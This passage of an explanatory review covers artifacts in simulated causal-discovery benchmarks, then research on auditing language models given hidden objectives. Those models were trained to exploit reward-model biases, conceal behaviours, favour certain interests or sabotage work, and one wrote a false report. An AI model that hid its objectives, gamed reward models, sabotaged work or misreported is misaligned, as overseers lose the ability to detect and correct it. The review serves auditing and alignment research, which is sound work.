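| Simulator | Variance cue | R² cue | Limits on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual simulation | Strong | Often strong | Variance grows along the graph |
| Standardised at the end | Removed | Unchanged | Noise almost vanishes in later variables |
| Internally standardised | Removed | Weak in sparse graphs | With common weights, each cause's effect is half to twice the size of the noise |
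| Unitless generator | Removed on average | Mild and reversed | Designed for linear models; assumes that more causes mean less noise |

The last two also discard any information that real units might carry. NOTEARS had far outperformed most other methods on the usual data, but it did much worse on data from every alternative generator that Herman and colleagues tried.

### A cue in the graph itself

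Rescaling the variables cannot remove a pattern in the graph itself. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found such a pattern in how many relatives each variable has. A variable's relatives are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of them affects. In A → C ← B, A's relatives are A and C, B's are B and C, and C's are all three. The number of relatives never falls along an arrow, and in commonly simulated graphs it tends to rise. Relatives are normally correlated, so a program can estimate how many a variable has by counting the variables that correlate with it.

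Sorting by this count worked well on internally standardised data with one or two arrows per variable, a very common density in the literature. On data from the unitless generator, it matched or beat sorting by R² for moderately sparse graphs. R²-sortability was high in the internally standardised data in these experiments, whereas Herman and colleagues had found a reversed pattern in dense graphs. The two teams drew their weights differently, which may explain the disagreement.

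This cue is only partly a shortcut. Reisach and colleagues proved that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the equivalence class contains only the true graph, so independence tests alone could in principle find the direction of every arrow. Simulated graphs may therefore be easier to recover than real ones, even for a method that uses no artifact. In published graphs of real systems, the agreement between the number of relatives and the causal order ranged from 0.50 (chance level) to 0.96.

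### Sortability in real data

The patterns would be less of a problem if real systems had them too. Checking this requires real data with a known graph. Lohse and Wahl adapted both measures to time series and applied them to data from the Causal Chamber, a set of physical devices whose designers know what affects what. They also applied them to extreme flows in four river networks, treating the direction of flow as the causal order. The table also includes the protein data that the 2021 and 2023 papers analysed.

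| Data | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Chamber (17 datasets) | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| River networks (4) | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| Protein signalling | 0.57 and 0.65 | 0.79 |

Variance therefore rises along the causal order in the Chamber and falls along it in the rivers. To explain this, Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that noise builds up with distance from the Chamber's controls, and that extreme flows have less effect where a river is wider. They conclude that it may be premature to dismiss the scale of data as arbitrary.

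These results show that real data can have strong patterns, but they don't justify sorting by increasing variance in general, since that would nearly reverse the correct order for the Danube. A researcher needs a physical reason to expect one direction, and Lohse and Wahl concede that such knowledge may make causal discovery unnecessary. Knowing the direction doesn't guarantee a good graph. On the Danube data, sorting by decreasing variance gave an F1 score of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for a random order and 0.56 for PCMCI+, a method based on independence tests. On one Chamber dataset, though, sorting by increasing variance scored 0.37, compared with 0.25 for a random order and 0.08 for PCMCI+.

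The protein data have 11 variables and 17 arrows that experts agree on. In the 2023 tests, the methods averaged between 43.7 and 48.4 errors about the effects of interventions, compared with 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows. The large differences between methods on simulated data mostly disappeared on the protein data.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) proposes that researchers could state sortability as an assumption instead of treating it only as an artifact to remove. A user could then judge whether the assumption is plausible for a particular system.

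### Networks trained on simulated graphs

NOTEARS follows a fixed procedure, but some newer methods learn theirs from simulated examples. AVICI, for instance, is a network trained on many simulated datasets with known graphs to predict the graph from a whole dataset. Ormaniec and colleagues tested a public version trained on data standardised at the end, and it did worse on internally standardised data. They suspect that it had learned to use the rising correlations, but the drop is not conclusive evidence of this, since internally standardised data also differ from its training data in other ways, such as the amount of noise.

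*Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) reports that AVICI scored 97.8 on simulated data similar to its training set and 62.3 on the real protein data. The paper attributes the drop to artifacts of the synthetic training data, but the protein data also differ from the simulations in many other ways, and other methods do poorly on them too. In the paper's tests on simulated data, unfamiliar graphs, mechanisms or noise were enough to lower accuracy. Accuracy fell even when the training data had included every component and only their combination was new.

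Later results on real data are mixed. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that a network pretrained on synthetic causal models did worse on the Causal Chamber and on simulated gene data than on the paper's synthetic benchmarks. *CDFM* (2026), whose network also trained only on synthetic data, claims successful transfer to the Chamber and to 95 real pairs of variables with a known cause and effect. Variance rises along the causal order in nearly all the Chamber's datasets, so a network given raw values could score well there by sorting the variables by variance. The Chamber result would be stronger evidence if the network did equally well on standardised data.

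*FoundCause* (2026) tries to prevent such shortcuts during training. It distorts causes and effects alike in the simulated data, so a distortion alone does not indicate causal direction. This protects against the artifacts its developers add, but not necessarily against those the simulator itself produces, such as the number of relatives.

Testing these networks on new simulated graphs has the same weakness as testing language models on new puzzles from a generator they saw in training. *CausalArena* (2026) warns that a network's training distribution may now include the one used to test it. Its benchmark therefore combines 1,000 synthetic systems with 100 based on scientific formulas and 100 modelled on real-world processes. All 1,200 are still simulations, because the benchmark needs systems whose causal graphs are known.

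## Language models given hidden objectives to test auditors

No experiment shows what objective a language model is pursuing. Its answers may fit many different objectives, its description of itself may be false, and nobody can yet identify an objective from its billions of parameters. So when an auditor examines an ordinary model, nobody can check whether a hidden objective the auditor reports is real, or whether the auditor missed one.

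Researchers train an aim or habit into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known exercise of this kind is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective was to give whatever answers reward models score highly. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training.

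1. The model read synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places and for answers that recommend films.
2. It then trained to give answers that exploit most of these biases.
3. Further training made it less likely to mention the objective when asked.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. One successful technique used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting these features, so at least some teams could look inside the network as well as chat with it.

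Marks and colleagues also had the model write text in roles other than the assistant's. It revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. At the higher rate, twenty independent samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one that revealed something, though an auditor would still have to recognise it.

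Both methods revealed almost nothing in the replication, which used the same documents but a different base model and a simpler form of training. A sparse autoencoder looked more promising because one of its features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, even though the autoencoder had never trained on the model or its documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

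Human teams are hard to find and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated investigator found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of runs, and that combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. As with seeded bugs, these rates would apply to objectives that arise naturally only if those were equally easy to find.

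### Whether the model has the intended objective

The people who train such a model know what data they used, but not exactly what the model learned from it. A model trained to exploit 46 biases might have picked up 46 separate habits and no general objective. An auditor who reported only the habits would then be right, but would be marked wrong under the answer key.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested for this by leaving five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these biases in the documents but had never trained on answers that exploited them. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It made the model exploit the five untrained biases more often too, which is what a general objective would produce. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, but without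 the test both versions would have received the same label.

### AuditBench

A single model cannot show which auditing tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. All the main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

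The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into models. One used 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers further trained each model not to, using one of two methods. One used only examples of answers that did not disclose the behaviour, while the other, KTO, also used examples of answers that did.

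An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the behaviour. The table gives the success rate over all models for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
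| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the agent scored about 35% with the same three tools, no better than with chat alone. One reason is that the agent seldom used them. It never asked the model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those faults.

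Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, models trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure, and 22.2% on the hardest, models trained on conversations and with KTO. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Tools that read the network's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by three to four points on both KTO groups.

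The highest scores may partly reflect how the models were trained. With the helper model, the tool that continues raw text found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Those models were trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour, so a tool that makes them write documents is well suited to recovering some of that text. If a behaviour arises as a side effect of ordinary training, there may be no such documents to recover.

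The scoring also doesn't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An investigator that knew the list of fourteen behaviours could name ten without examining the model and succeed 71% of the time. This could become a problem if later investigators have been trained on the published list.

### An audit with harmless models among the suspects

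Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to conceal it. They also included two harmless versions that had no sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results.

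The auditor classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing this by coin toss is 1 in 32, so the result is fair evidence of skill, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but too few to raise their averages noticeably. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

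The choice of harmless models also affected how hard the saboteurs were to detect. Both harmless models had been given extra training and misbehaved more than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the public version. But an auditor could then have succeeded just by noticing signs of extra training.

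The label "harmless" is also limited because it means only that nobody trained the model to sabotage. One model with this label wrote a clearly false report during the tests. An auditor who flagged it would have found a real fault missing from the answer key, like a bug that was already in a program before testers inserted others.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Most of the models in this section come from narrow fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on data about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that an auditor can often identify the subject by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text.

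At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations.

1. Run both versions of the model on the same 10,000 passages, mostly ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the differences over all passages.

If the lists had only two numbers, and the differences on three passages were (3, 1), (3, −2) and (3, 1), the average would be (3, 0). Averaging cancels out the changes that depend on the passage and leaves the shift that the fine-tuned model applies to everything it reads.

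Minder and colleagues interpreted this shift in two ways. First, they used the model itself to translate the shift into words, and between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Second, they added a multiple of the shift to the model's activations as it wrote. With the shift added, a model trained to love cats wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

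They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had trained on.

| Information available to the agent | General subject found | Most details found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Shift only | 82% | 24% |
| Shift and 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |

The agent thus used the artifact, whereas Xin found no sign that policies exploit the style differences in GooseReason. On ten models trained on false facts, comparison with a version from before any chat training worked about as well as comparison with the version from just before fine-tuning.

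### Why the shift appears and how to weaken it

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant bias towards baking helps the model predict all of them, and there are no documents on other subjects where that bias would make its predictions worse. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model but restored its activations along the direction of the shift to their values from before fine-tuning. In the small example, this means restoring the first number and leaving the second unchanged.

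The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, so the shift had been helping with those documents. Two of the three models predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third predicted it slightly worse, but no worse than when the researchers restored an unrelated direction.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the shift, and even one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the level for identifying the general subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, considerably so for Llama 3.2 1B. The shift may therefore have weakened partly because the trained behaviour did.

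Chat training on broad data left little or no trace. A tool that compares two versions of a model will therefore probably score higher on narrowly trained models than on one whose hidden aim came from ordinary training. The tools in *AuditBench* examine only the finished model, so they cannot compute the difference between versions, although that difference may still affect the activations they read.

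### The same behaviour from seven kinds of training

Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to believe false facts about cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines in military contexts, using seven training methods for each behaviour. To separate the effect of training from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all versions showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

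Four tools for reading internal activity still gave very different results. For most combinations of behaviour and tool, results differed substantially between the easiest and hardest versions. No training method was easiest in every case, so subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark's scores cannot correct for these differences.

One of the seven methods imitates ordinary development more closely than the others. The researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training, for which the data are public, and changed some of the examples to fit the behaviour. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than models fine-tuned after the original training. Models that learned the behaviour from another model's answers were generally even harder to interpret.

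These models have only about a billion parameters, and nobody has a naturally occurring hidden behaviour whose content is known to compare them with. The results show that scores depend on the training method, but they don't show which method gives the right score.

### Models that training has damaged

Narrow training can also make an audit harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give the example of models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained them to answer with only "yes" or "no", and when someone asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reasons.

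Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with DPO, using the same rules, which restored much of their general ability. In the models whose ability improved most, the rules also tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, where success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. Both results are only correlations, and the 19 models are not independent tests because they share only three behaviours.

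An unrealistic model can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is. The shift found by Minder and colleagues helps auditors, while general damage to a model seems to hinder at least some tools.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, partly because some models trained on such a mixture had lost ability. That loss may have another cause, since Szablewski and colleagues later found many duplicates in the chat data they had mixed in.

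Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

The behaviour ranges from absent at q = 0 to full strength at q = 1, and a developer can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and does little damage. This reportedly preserved ability and natural-looking output better on a new set of models with demographic biases in medical reasoning.

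### Networks built around a known program

Some interpretability researchers try to identify which parts of a network carry out each step of a computation. They call the parts responsible for a task a circuit. This work also lacks ground-truth labels, because nobody knows what algorithm a trained network has learned.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that takes an algorithm chosen in advance, written as a short program, and turns it into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

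| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: mark each "x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: average the marks so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler assigns each step to a layer and each result to its own place in the activations. A researcher can then check whether an interpretability tool identifies the right layers.

But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. A tool could find much of the circuit just by looking for the nonzero parts, and this shortcut would fail on a trained network.

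Gupta and colleagues train ordinary networks to follow a known program. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network. Then, in both the program and the network, they replace a step's result on one input with its result on another. For example, they could run the program on "acac" but use the marks from step 1 for "xacx". The program then outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, although "acac" contains no "x". Training penalises the network if swapping the activations in the assigned part doesn't have the same effect.

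When Gupta and colleagues used only this penalty, parts of the networks outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so the label was wrong even though the networks gave correct answers. They added another penalty that applied whenever swapping activations in an unassigned part changed the output. The resulting networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks.

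*InterpBench* contains 86 such networks, and Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns what parts of the network it can leave out. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two. A version of edge attribution patching did about as well as ACDC.

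The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap test. The circuits used as labels may also not be entirely correct, because some parts outside them affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them. However, many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

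Each network is also very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That argument is weaker for gradient-based methods, which may fail because of how these networks were trained.
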